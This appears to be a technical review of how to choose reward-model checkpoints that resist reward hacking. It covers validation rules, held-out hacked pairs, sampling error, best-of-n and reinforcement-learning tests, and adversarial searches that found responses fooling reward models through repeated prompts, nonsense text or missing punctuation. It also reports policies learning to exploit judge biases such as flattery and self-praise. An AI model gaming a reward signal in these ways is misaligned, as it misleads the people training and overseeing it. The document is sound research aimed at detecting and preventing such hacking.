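The fine-tuned models may have done poorly because they barely trained. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on many language models. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about 100 steps. The *lora primer* in the company's documentation warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

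Short runs need a higher learning rate because LoRA starts with B at zero, which makes the product B · A zero and the model identical to the original. While B is small, changes to A have almost no effect. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step. In Liu and colleagues' runs, an element of B could reach only about 0.0006 after 118 steps or 0.0009 after 177, even if every step moved it in the same direction. By comparison, with a common initialisation and a model width of 4,096, the elements of A start at a scale of about 0.016. The runs probably ended during this slow early phase.

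Yang and colleagues trained reward models with LoRA for much longer, running two epochs on 40,000 to 400,000 pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twice that of Liu and colleagues. Even their smaller dataset gives about 5,000 steps in batches of 16. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far the weights can move. By this measure, 5,000 steps could move the weights 56 to 85 times as far as the runs of Liu and colleagues, ignoring any changes in the learning rate during training. However, Yang and colleagues were turning language models into reward models, which needs more training than correcting a finished reward model. Small changes to the weights can also substantially affect scores, and the 6- or 7-point improvement shows that the fine-tuned models learned something.

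Weak baselines are a common problem in research on LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-examined nine proposed improvements to LoRA, whose inventors had often reported large gains over the plain version after tuning that version little or not at all. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for all eight models, which range from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, whereas HARVE's strength was different for each model.

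Light training and poor checkpoint selection are partly competing explanations. If the models were trained too little, the validation loss was probably still falling when training stopped, at least on a validation set with hacked pairs. The rule would then have kept the last checkpoint, which was probably also the most resistant to hacking. Selection could have done serious harm only if the loss began to rise early while resistance to hacked responses kept improving. That is most plausible if the validation set contained only general pairs, especially ones the model had already seen.

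A rough calculation shows how much harm the rule could have done. If Liu and colleagues saved one checkpoint per epoch, the rule always kept the first, and the gold-preference rate would have kept rising at the same pace, three epochs would have produced gains of about 17 and 22 points instead of 5.7 and 7.3. The two averages would then have reached 79% and 84%, closing most of the gap with HARVE. The published results are also consistent with the opposite extreme, in which the rule always kept the last checkpoint, resistance rose throughout, and selection did no harm.

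### Scoring every checkpoint

Scoring every saved checkpoint would show how much the lowest-loss rule contributed. If Liu and colleagues kept only the selected ones, other researchers could repeat the runs:

1. Train each model on both mixes with the original settings and several seeds, saving a checkpoint every ten steps or so. The unchanged original model should count as the checkpoint at step zero.
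2. Compute each checkpoint's loss separately on held-out general pairs and on the hacked development pairs. One can then calculate the loss for any mixture of the two.
3. Record the gold-preference rate and the average score gap on target and non-target types, along with accuracy on RM-Bench.
4. Choose one checkpoint by the lowest loss and another by the gold-preference rate on the development pairs, then compare the two on the test set.

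If the lowest-loss checkpoint does about as well on the test set as the one with the highest gold-preference rate in development, the rule was not the problem. If it does much worse, the difference directly estimates how much the rule lowered test performance. The losses on the two kinds of pair would also show whether the choice depended on the mix of pairs in the validation set.

The checkpoint with the highest gold-preference rate on the test set would give a generous upper limit on what any selection rule could achieve with those training runs. If even this checkpoint scored far below HARVE, no selection rule could have closed the gap. Luck would make its rate a little too high, since the target types of one model have only about 200 to 280 test pairs, and a rate near 70% therefore has a standard error of about 3 points.

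Repeating the runs with higher learning rates and more epochs would test the explanation that training was too light. That explanation would be right if the last checkpoint's gold-preference rate rose steeply with the learning rate. Training only the reward head on the same hacked pairs, in another set of runs, would separate the effect of changing the head from the effect of HARVE's particular edit.

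All of this would take little computing time. Yang and colleagues needed 93.6 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model for two epochs on 40,000 pairs, with the same limit on text length. At that rate, training a model of that size would take about 2.2 GPU-hours on the 3:1 mix and about 3.3 on the 5:1 mix. Training all eight models once on each mix would take roughly 40 to 50 GPU-hours, although the 20-billion-parameter model would probably need more than one processor.

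## Choosing by held-out hacked pairs and other fixed tests

A developer can score every checkpoint on pairs of gold and hacked responses and keep the one that most often prefers the gold response, instead of the one with the lowest validation loss. This takes little compute, because 1,000 pairs need only 2,000 scores from each checkpoint and no policy training. But developers can only build pairs for hacks they already know about, and with a small set of pairs, many differences between checkpoints are due to chance.

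### Building the pairs and holding out whole types

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the types of hack that matter for the intended use, such as invented citations or missing caveats.
2. For each type, write gold responses and make altered copies that contain one flaw but otherwise match in length and tone.
3. Assign some types to training, others to selection and others to the final test. Hold out some examples of the training types as well.
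4. Score every checkpoint on the selection pairs, and choose one by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Score the chosen checkpoint on the test pairs, once.

Writing the pairs is most of the work. Liu and colleagues needed two lawyers and three law students for their legal pairs, even with a language model writing the hacked versions. *PreferenceHack*, a larger set from *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), has six groups of pairs, each with 80 examples for training and 920 for evaluation.

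Whole types need holding out because new examples of a trained type show only whether the checkpoint has learned that type. Researchers who study classifiers under distribution shift faced the same problem earlier. They call each source of data a domain (one hospital, for example) and want a model that works in domains it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, separated three ways of choosing a model, which researchers had often used without distinguishing them:

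- Training-domain validation uses held-out data from the training domains. The lowest-loss rule on ordinary preference pairs is the equivalent for reward models.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains once for each domain, leaving that domain out, and averages the accuracies on the omitted domains. With eight types of hack, this takes eight runs. It can choose a setting such as the number of training steps, which the developer then uses in a final run on all eight types.
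- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, uses data from the domain in which the final test takes place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each algorithm only 20 such looks.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that oracle selection gives better test results than training-domain validation but leaks information about the test. It recommends using several test domains, because selection can't easily fit them all. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) offers a compromise, which is to reserve a separate domain for validation. It also cites an earlier finding that, on one standard image dataset, most of the gains from specialised methods vanished once researchers stopped selecting on the test environment. A developer who selects and tests reward-model checkpoints on the same types of hack could likewise see gains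 that don't carry over to other types.

### Three rules that choose different checkpoints

Once every checkpoint has a rate for each type of hack, the developer has to combine those rates to choose a checkpoint. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, lists average-domain and worst-domain validation as separate selection rules, and both can be applied with types of hack in place of domains. A third option is to choose the checkpoint with the best average rate among those whose loss on general pairs stays below a limit.

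In this invented example, each type has the same number of pairs, and the limit is 0.03 above the lowest general loss:

| Checkpoint | General loss | Invented citations | Missing caveats | Off-topic answers | Average rate | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 72% | 66% | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| B | 0.54 | 84% | 60% | 81% | 75% | 60% |
| C | 0.60 | 94% | 52% | 91% | 79% | 52% |
| D | 0.63 | 77% | 70% | 75% | 74% | 70% |

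Checkpoint C has the highest average, and D has the highest score on its worst type. Only A and B meet the limit on general loss. B has the higher average, but the lowest-loss rule would choose A.

The average suits a developer who expects a known mixture of hacks, such as the mistakes of a fixed policy under best-of-4. The average depends on how many pairs of each type the set contains, so a set of mostly missing-caveat pairs would favour D. The worst type matters more under strong optimisation, because the policy can shift towards whichever flaw the checkpoint rewards. Checkpoint C prefers the gold response to one with missing caveats only slightly more often than chance, and reinforcement learning could exploit that regardless of how C does on other types.

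The limit on general loss rules out a checkpoint that resists hacks but has become poor at scoring ordinary responses. But C's loss might be higher only because its score gaps are wider, and a limit on accuracy, or on loss after temperature scaling, would avoid rejecting it for that reason. The size of the limit depends on how much general quality the developer is willing to give up, and raising it from 0.03 to 0.08 would change the choice from B to C.

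### Sampling error

For a true rate p and n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A rate of 75% has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points on Liu and colleagues' 79 development pairs and 1.4 points on their 967 test pairs. The 95% interval from the development pairs therefore extends nearly 10 points in each direction.

The worst-type rule is more sensitive to this error. Splitting 79 pairs among eight types leaves about ten per type. A checkpoint with a true rate of 75% on every type would have a lowest measured rate of about 55% on average, because the lowest of eight noisy rates usually falls below the true rate. With 920 pairs per type, as in *PreferenceHack*, each rate has a standard error of only 1.4 points.

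Checkpoints score the same pairs, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose one checkpoint ranks 59 of 79 pairs correctly and a later one ranks 64. The difference is 6.3 points. If the two had scored separate sets of pairs, its standard error would be 6.6 points. But neighbouring checkpoints agree on most pairs, and the pairs on which they agree cancel out. If b is the number of pairs that only the later checkpoint gets right and c the number that only the earlier one gets right, the standard error of the difference is

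√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 6 and c = 1, this is 3.3 points, half the earlier figure. A 6-to-1 split is still weak evidence, since seven tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly 12.5% of the time. With 967 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be about 73 to 12, which would almost never happen by chance.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report confidence intervals of about ±3 points for six reward models, based on roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs in each of three domains. They conclude that sampling variation does not explain the rankings. But in one domain, three of the models have accuracies of 71.8%, 71.0% and 70.6%, so their order could easily be due to chance.

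Adding more pairs of the same types also doesn't reduce the error that comes from which types were chosen. The 13 rates that Liu and colleagues report for GRM-Llama-3.2 have a standard deviation of about 23 points. If those types were a random sample of all possible hacks, the average over them would have a standard error of about 6.3 points, compared with 1.4 points from the number of pairs alone. Checkpoints of one run probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so the differences between them should vary less from type to type than the rates do. A developer can check this by computing the difference separately for each type.

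### Why the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test

Luck tends to make the highest of several measured rates too high, just as it tends to make the lowest of several validation losses too low. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 75%. If their errors on 79 pairs were independent, the highest measured rate would average about 82.5%. In the paired example above, the errors have a correlation of about 0.75, which halves the excess, so the highest rate would average about 79%. With 967 pairs and the same correlation, it would average about 76%.

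Despite this bias, the checkpoint with the highest average rate is still the best guess if all checkpoints have scored the same pairs and the developer has no other information. But only a separate test set gives a fair estimate of how that checkpoint will do on new pairs. If the developer sees a disappointing result and goes back to pick another checkpoint, the test set becomes a second selection set.

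### Whether fixed tests predict results in use

A better score on a fixed test matters only if optimising against the reward model then produces better responses. The studies that examine this compare separate reward models, not checkpoints of one run, and most use general preference pairs rather than hacked pairs.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models of 8 billion parameters on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The paper measured each proxy's accuracy on the pairs of RewardBench, a general benchmark. It also measured how much optimising against the proxy raised the gold reward, as a share of the rise from optimising against the gold reward directly. The Spearman rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement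 learning without a KL penalty.

The researchers call this a weak relationship, although 0.75 is fairly high. Flipping different shares of labels made the ten models vary widely in quality, which makes prediction easier than it would be among neighbouring checkpoints. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent ones would.

More useful for designing a test is what changed the correlation:

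- Calibration error hardly predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier argument that the calibration part of the validation loss is no help in choosing a checkpoint for best-of-n.
- For best-of-n on maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the results, while accuracy on other categories reached at most 0.34. In reinforcement learning, matching the category of prompt did not consistently help.
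- For best-of-n, the most predictive pairs set a response of middling quality against a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they set a very good response against a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards better responses.
- Responses from the policy itself were not consistently better test material than responses from other language models.
- Five ranked responses per prompt predicted results slightly better than two. For best-of-n, accuracy on all five had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.64 for single pairs.

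*RewardBench 2*, a much larger study, had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from the same policy on seven evaluations, which included maths, coding and factual questions. The benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these evaluations. By the earlier formula for restriction of range, the correlation would fall to about 0.17 among models with a tenth of the spread in benchmark scores.

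The same benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about 60. Policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy had different base models, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

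All checkpoints of a run have the same base model, so that mismatch does not affect the choice between them. The plateau is more of a problem, because two checkpoints several benchmark points apart might produce equally good policies. But the plateau doesn't show that the reward models are equally resistant to hacking, because the researchers reported the best intermediate policy from each setup, which hides any decline later in training.

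### Accuracy and the variance of rewards

Accuracy predicts reinforcement learning poorly partly because it ignores how far apart the scores are. If a reward model scores nearly all of the policy's own responses to a prompt alike, the training algorithm has almost nothing to reinforce, even if every ranking is correct. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which is the variance of these scores. Dividing every score gap by 10 divides the variance by 100, so this lower bound rises by a factor of about 4.6.

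To test this, they trained five reward models for a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed in how many training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own responses instead of pairs from an existing dataset. A sixth model was the gold reward with its score gaps compressed but its rankings unchanged. The researchers put all the scores on the same scale before comparing them:

| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
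|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (compressed gold reward) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of reinforcement learning, the increase in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

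The compressed gold reward accounts for much of the −0.28 correlation. Ranking the five trained models by accuracy on the policy's responses gives exactly the same order as ranking them by reward variance, while accuracy on the dataset's responses gives nearly the reverse order. A developer with only the dataset's pairs would have chosen the model trained on none of the policy's responses, and Razin and colleagues found that such models tended to cause reward hacking.

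Variance also measures the speed of early training more than resistance to hacking. A checkpoint that gives very high scores to a common flaw also has high variance. In a second experiment with four published reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in gold reward, because it was inaccurate. For best-of-n, by contrast, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal whatever its variance.

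### Newer attempts to count only harmful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, propose a test that depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Reinforcement learning generally makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's current average for the prompt, and less likely if they score below it. A wrong ranking between two low-scoring responses should therefore do little harm. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

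score of the rejected response < the larger of (score of the preferred response, policy's average score).

Suppose a checkpoint scores a hacked response at 1.2 and the gold one at 0.9, while the policy's responses to that prompt average 2.0. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the policy's average were 0.5, it would be an error under both. To use harm-aware accuracy on hacked pairs, a developer would need to sample a few responses per prompt from the policy and score them with each checkpoint.

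Shang and colleagues trained each of four policies with 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. These correlations are much weaker than the 0.61 from the experiment with flipped labels, perhaps because published reward models differ in many ways besides label noise.

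Two judges can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that write an explanation before choosing between responses. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks, yet a policy trained with one kept improving while a policy trained with the other collapsed. On one of the benchmarks, the judge whose policy collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other. A reward model that outputs only a score gives no reasons to inspect, but hacked pairs provide some of the same information because they keep features such as citations or fluent style while removing the quality that usually comes with them.

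The evidence for tests built for a particular use is less certain. Scores on Ma and colleagues' benchmark of users' personal preferences had Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results. They call the benchmark a "faithful predictor", but they tested six reward models, and with that number a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, had a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results in that field, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*. The reported p-values imply a sample of about nine reward models, which is far too few to show that the specialised test is better.

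### Tests that need no new labels

Developers can also make a harder test from pairs they already have. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, so the original labels still apply. The changes include paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting quotation marks around everything and renaming variables in code.

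Some changes expose a specific shortcut. In the benchmark's maths pairs, the correct solution always had its answer in a box, while the wrong solution had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy dropped from over 95% to 73%. Of seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the choice of test affects which model a developer would keep.

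To choose a checkpoint, a developer could apply such changes to the validation pairs and compare accuracy on the changed pairs. The drop in accuracy alone would be a poor criterion, because a checkpoint that has learned very little has little accuracy to lose. Wu and colleagues' own comparison shows how the two accuracies can disagree. They trained one reward model normally and another to give paraphrases similar scores:

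| Reward model | Chat, original | Chat, changed | Difficult chat, original | Difficult chat, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 93.6% | 78.3% | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Similar scores for paraphrases | 90.5% | 82.6% | 66.4% | 57.7% |

Choosing by the original pairs would keep the normally trained model, whereas choosing by the changed pairs would keep the model trained on paraphrases. In best-of-64, an AI judge more often preferred the responses chosen by the model trained on paraphrases, whose highest win rate across all the settings tested was 59%. This supports using the changed pairs, although the judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases. On safety prompts, the model trained on paraphrases was less accurate on both original and changed pairs.

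Tests that use only changes that preserve meaning can't replace hacked pairs. An invented citation or a missing caveat changes what a response says, so a checkpoint could pass all 28 tests and still reward both flaws.

### Hacks that are missing from the test

The main objection to any fixed test is that a policy may find a hack the test doesn't include. How serious this is depends on whether a reward model that resists one type of hack also resists others.

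Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model's performance on one set of types often doesn't predict its performance on another. Across their eight published reward models, the correlation between the rate on the legal types and the rate on the five general types is only about 0.05. With so few models, the true correlation could be substantial in either direction. But a developer who had chosen by the legal pairs would have picked InternLM2-reward (20B), which scored 82.7% on them. It scored 76.6% on the general types, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 scored 88.5%.

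Fine-tuning on the legal types also carried over very little. The average rate on the general pairs with polished but flawed answers went from 79.8% to 79.1% with the 3:1 mix and 81.0% with the 5:1 mix. One of the eight models, RM-Mistral, shows what a test without held-out types can miss:

| RM-Mistral | Surface tricks | Broken reasoning | Pleasing the user | Off-topic answers | Style over substance |
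|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8% | 79.3% | 78.6% | 47.4% | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned, 3:1 mix | 94.4% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuned, 5:1 mix | 94.9% | 82.1% | 93.3% | 57.5% | 76.2% |

The two fine-tuned versions are practically tied on the first three groups, which contain the legal types used in training, but the 5:1 version is more than 11 points better on both groups of held-out types. A developer with only legal pairs would have had no good reason to prefer the 5:1 version. This is the most extreme case among the eight models, and differences between checkpoints of one run may be smaller.

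Other evidence suggests that hacks fall into families. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers three kinds: flattering the user, writing longer answers and gaming code tests. A detector trained on flattery recognised length hacks fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that the detector rates a hacked response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between code gaming and either of the other two. Paraphrase training transferred more widely in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where it cut the drop in chat accuracy caused by the other changes from 15.9 to 8.3 points. But none of those changes alters which response is better, so they may be one family too.

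The hack types held out for selection should therefore come from different families than those held out for testing. RewardHackBench lists invented legal sources and irrelevant legal citations as separate types, but a checkpoint that learns to penalize citations could do well on both.

A fixed test can also include flaws that a policy never exploits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted one bias at a time in an AI judge and trained policies against it. On both datasets, the policies learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise. They did not learn to exploit a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset, or a bias towards a certain format on the other. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare in those two cases for the policy to discover in the available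 training time.

Shang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified policy. If the reward model is wrong only about responses that the initial policy rarely produces, those errors barely affect training up to a given time. But the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run could matter in a long one. A developer can count how often each type of flaw in a test appears in a few thousand of the policy's own responses to estimate which types the policy could easily learn to exploit, and can give those types more weight when choosing a checkpoint.

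## Choosing by optimising against each checkpoint

A developer can look for hacks that no fixed test includes by optimising against every checkpoint and measuring the gold reward of the resulting responses. Best-of-n needs the least compute because all the checkpoints can score the same set of responses. Reinforcement learning and automated search need more, but they reach responses that best-of-n is unlikely to produce.

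### The best-of-n test

The test has five steps:

1. Sample N responses to each prompt from the policy, once.
2. Give every response a gold reward.
3. Score every response with every checkpoint.
4. For each checkpoint, sort the responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest.
5. Compute the expected gold reward of best-of-n for each n up to N, and average it over the prompts.

The fifth step doesn't need fresh samples for each n. Coste and colleagues use an unbiased estimator that averages over every possible set of n responses out of the N:

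expected gold reward = Σ (from i = n to N) of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · gold(i).

Here gold(i) is the gold reward of the response in position i of the sorted list, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Response i ranks highest in a set if the set contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. This is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets.

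Suppose the policy writes four responses with gold rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. From lowest score to highest, checkpoint A sorts them as 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, and checkpoint B sorts them as 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9. For n = 2, the weights on the four positions are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so A's expected gold reward is (0.5 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.433.

| n | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
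| 1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Both checkpoints rank three of the six pairs correctly, so they have the same accuracy. But B's mistakes are among low-scoring responses, where they do little harm, while A gives its highest score to the worst response.

Either checkpoint could have the lower validation loss. If each checkpoint's four scores are 1 point apart, the average loss over the six pairs is 1.21 for A and 0.87 for B, so the lowest-loss rule selects B. If A's top score is instead only 0.1 above its second, A's loss falls to 0.85 and the rule selects A, even though best-of-4 with A still returns the worst response.

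The test uses responses from the policy itself, so it avoids the mismatch between benchmark and policy responses that Razin and colleagues warn about. The estimate becomes noisier as n approaches N, and at n = N it depends on a single response per prompt, so it is sensible to make N several times the largest n of interest.

### Reading the curve

Each checkpoint now has a curve of gold reward against n, and the developer has to reduce it to something comparable. Here are two invented curves:

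| Checkpoint | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

A developer who plans to use best-of-16 should keep C, even though D has the higher peak and C overoptimises at higher n. The peak matters more if the developer hasn't yet decided how strongly to optimise. D's true peak may lie beyond n = 256, so the table gives only a lower limit for it.

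Another summary is the gap between the checkpoint's own score for the chosen responses and their gold reward. Gao and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign of how far optimisation has exploited the reward model. The two quantities must first be on a common scale, so they shifted each reward model's scores to make the initial policy average zero, then rescaled them to fit a validation set. A small gap alone is not enough to recommend a checkpoint. If the checkpoint's scores carry no information, the rescaling shrinks them towards zero, and the gap is small because neither the scores nor the gold reward rises.

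Having both checkpoints choose from the same responses makes the comparison more precise, as using the same pairs does in a fixed test. Suppose C and D choose differently on 40% of 500 prompts, and the gold rewards of those choices typically differ by 1. The standard error of the average difference is then about 0.028, so C's lead of 0.05 at n = 16 is a little under two standard errors. A fair estimate of the winner's gold reward again requires a fresh set of prompts.

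### Where the gold reward comes from

For some tasks, the developer can check answers automatically, by comparing maths answers with known solutions or running code against tests. *RewardBench 2* used evaluations of this kind for its best-of-16 comparison. Automatic checks don't cover most of what reward models are for, such as judging whether a legal answer has the right caveats.

People can judge the responses that the checkpoints choose. With ten checkpoints, 200 prompts and N = n = 64, the checkpoints choose at most 2,000 different responses out of 12,800, and neighbouring checkpoints will often choose the same one. Estimating a whole curve takes more judgments, but the weights fall quickly with a response's rank. At N = 256 and n = 64, the ten highest-scoring responses to a prompt carry about 95% of the weight.

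The gold model in research is usually a larger reward model, which may share the checkpoints' errors. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn that results from such experiments might not carry over to real preferences. In the example with four responses, suppose the gold model overrates the same response that A does, scoring it 0.95 instead of 0.1. Best-of-4 then appears to give 0.95 with A and 0.90 with B, so the developer wrongly keeps A.

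The measured success of an attack on a reward model can depend heavily on who judges it. In an NVIDIA experiment reported in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) generated responses meant to fool a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1. Human annotators agreed that the model had been wrong in 83% of the cases they judged, DeepSeek-R1 in 71%, and Llama 3 405B in only 24%. The two language models had to give the same verdict with the responses in either order, which lowers their figures somewhat. Llama 405B is also closely related to the attacked reward model, so shared errors may partly explain its low figure. For another reward model they attacked, Llama 405B's figure was slightly above the human one.

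### What the best-of-n test costs

Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 GPUs to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with both a reward model and the larger gold model. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and generated at most 256 tokens per response.

Few developers need that many responses. At the same rate, 256 responses to each of 500 prompts would take about 7 hours. Each further checkpoint adds only the time to score the 128,000 responses. Coste and colleagues' total includes scoring every response with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a checkpoint of that size should add less than 7 hours, and ten such checkpoints less than 72 hours. Larger policies and longer responses would increase these times roughly in proportion.

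The saving has a price in coverage. Best-of-12,500 reaches a KL of 8.4 nats, compared with about 4.5 for best-of-256.

### Why best-of-n can miss hacks that reinforcement learning finds

Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a very local search around the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so changes accumulate. They found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n.

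Suppose a hack combines three unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1% of responses, and the checkpoint rewards each feature separately. Only one response in a million has all three, so best-of-256 sampling produces the full hack on about 0.03% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can build up the hack one feature at a time. Once training has made the first feature common, about 1% of responses have both it and the second, and training can then make that pair common too.

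The KL figures exaggerate the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Most of Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs stayed below a KL of 150, which is many times what best-of-12,500 reaches. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal reward-model scores, the gold rewards looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable guide to a checkpoint's common errors, but it can reveal little about hacks that the initial policy almost never produces.

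### Short reinforcement-learning runs

A developer can train a policy briefly against each checkpoint and record the gold reward during training. All runs should start from the same policy and use the same prompts and KL penalty. The checkpoints' scores also need a common scale, since wider score gaps make the penalty weaker relative to the reward. Before training, Tamber and colleagues ran the initial policy on all the training prompts and normalised each reward model's scores using the mean and standard deviation of its scores for those responses.

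The run has to last long enough for hacking to begin. In an experiment with a gold reward model, policies trained with Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary reward models did best after about 50 steps. Reward models trained to resist hacking raised the best gold reward only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. In another experiment, with human preference data, policies did best after about 80 steps with the ordinary reward models and kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the resistant ones. A test that stopped at step 50 would have missed most of the resistant models' advantage, though a developer who always stops at step 50 has less need of it.

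A slow run can also look safe because the policy hasn't been optimised very far yet. Comparing two policies' gold rewards at the same normalised score, as well as at the same step, helps to distinguish slow learning from robustness.

Bukharin and colleagues say the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long a policy can train against it before hacking begins. But they chose their own checkpoints by score on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, perhaps because of the computing time required. Training one 8-billion-parameter policy took them about 192 A100 hours, six times as long as training the reward model, so training a policy against each of ten checkpoints would have taken about 1,920. Tamber and colleagues report that training a policy of the same size took about 144 hours on cheaper L40S processors.

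One compromise is to run best-of-n on every checkpoint and reinforcement learning on only the best two or three. This could discard the checkpoint that would have done best under reinforcement learning, so it may be worth including a slightly worse one from a different part of the training run.

### Searching for bad responses with high scores

Ordinary training looks for high scores and finds bad responses only by accident. A search can look for both at once. Bukharin and colleagues train an adversarial policy with a second reward model as a rough check on quality. If s₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and s₂ the score from the second one, the adversary's reward is

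s₁ − w · s₂ if s₁ is above T, and s₁ − c otherwise.

T is the average score of the initial policy's responses to the prompt, and c is a constant that makes any response scoring below T worth less than any scoring above it. The weight w is around 10, so the adversary gains most from responses that the second model scores very low.

In the experiment with a gold reward model, they counted an attack as successful if the target scored a response above average while its gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 test prompts, the adversary succeeded every time. A policy trained normally for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3%. They then attacked three leading published reward models and asked people to judge 50 responses for each method:

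| Reward model | Word swaps | Normal training, continued too long | Adversarial policy | Weakness the adversary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | 20% | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron (70B) | 13% | 24% | 83% | Nonsense in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron-4 (340B) | 18% | 18% | 79% | Missing punctuation |

The adversary seems to find weaknesses that a developer might never meet, since the figures for normal training are low. Bukharin and colleagues observed that overtrained policies often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

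*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a search that needs no adversarial training run. To find bad responses with high scores, the search starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each position, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and chooses among them mainly by the reward model's score for the text so far. Pathmanathan and Huang also reverse the search to find good responses with low scores. Random edits and prompts to a language model found overrated bad responses about as well, but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. The method assumes that a policy trained on reversed preferences writes bad responses, so the researchers had two other language models check the results.

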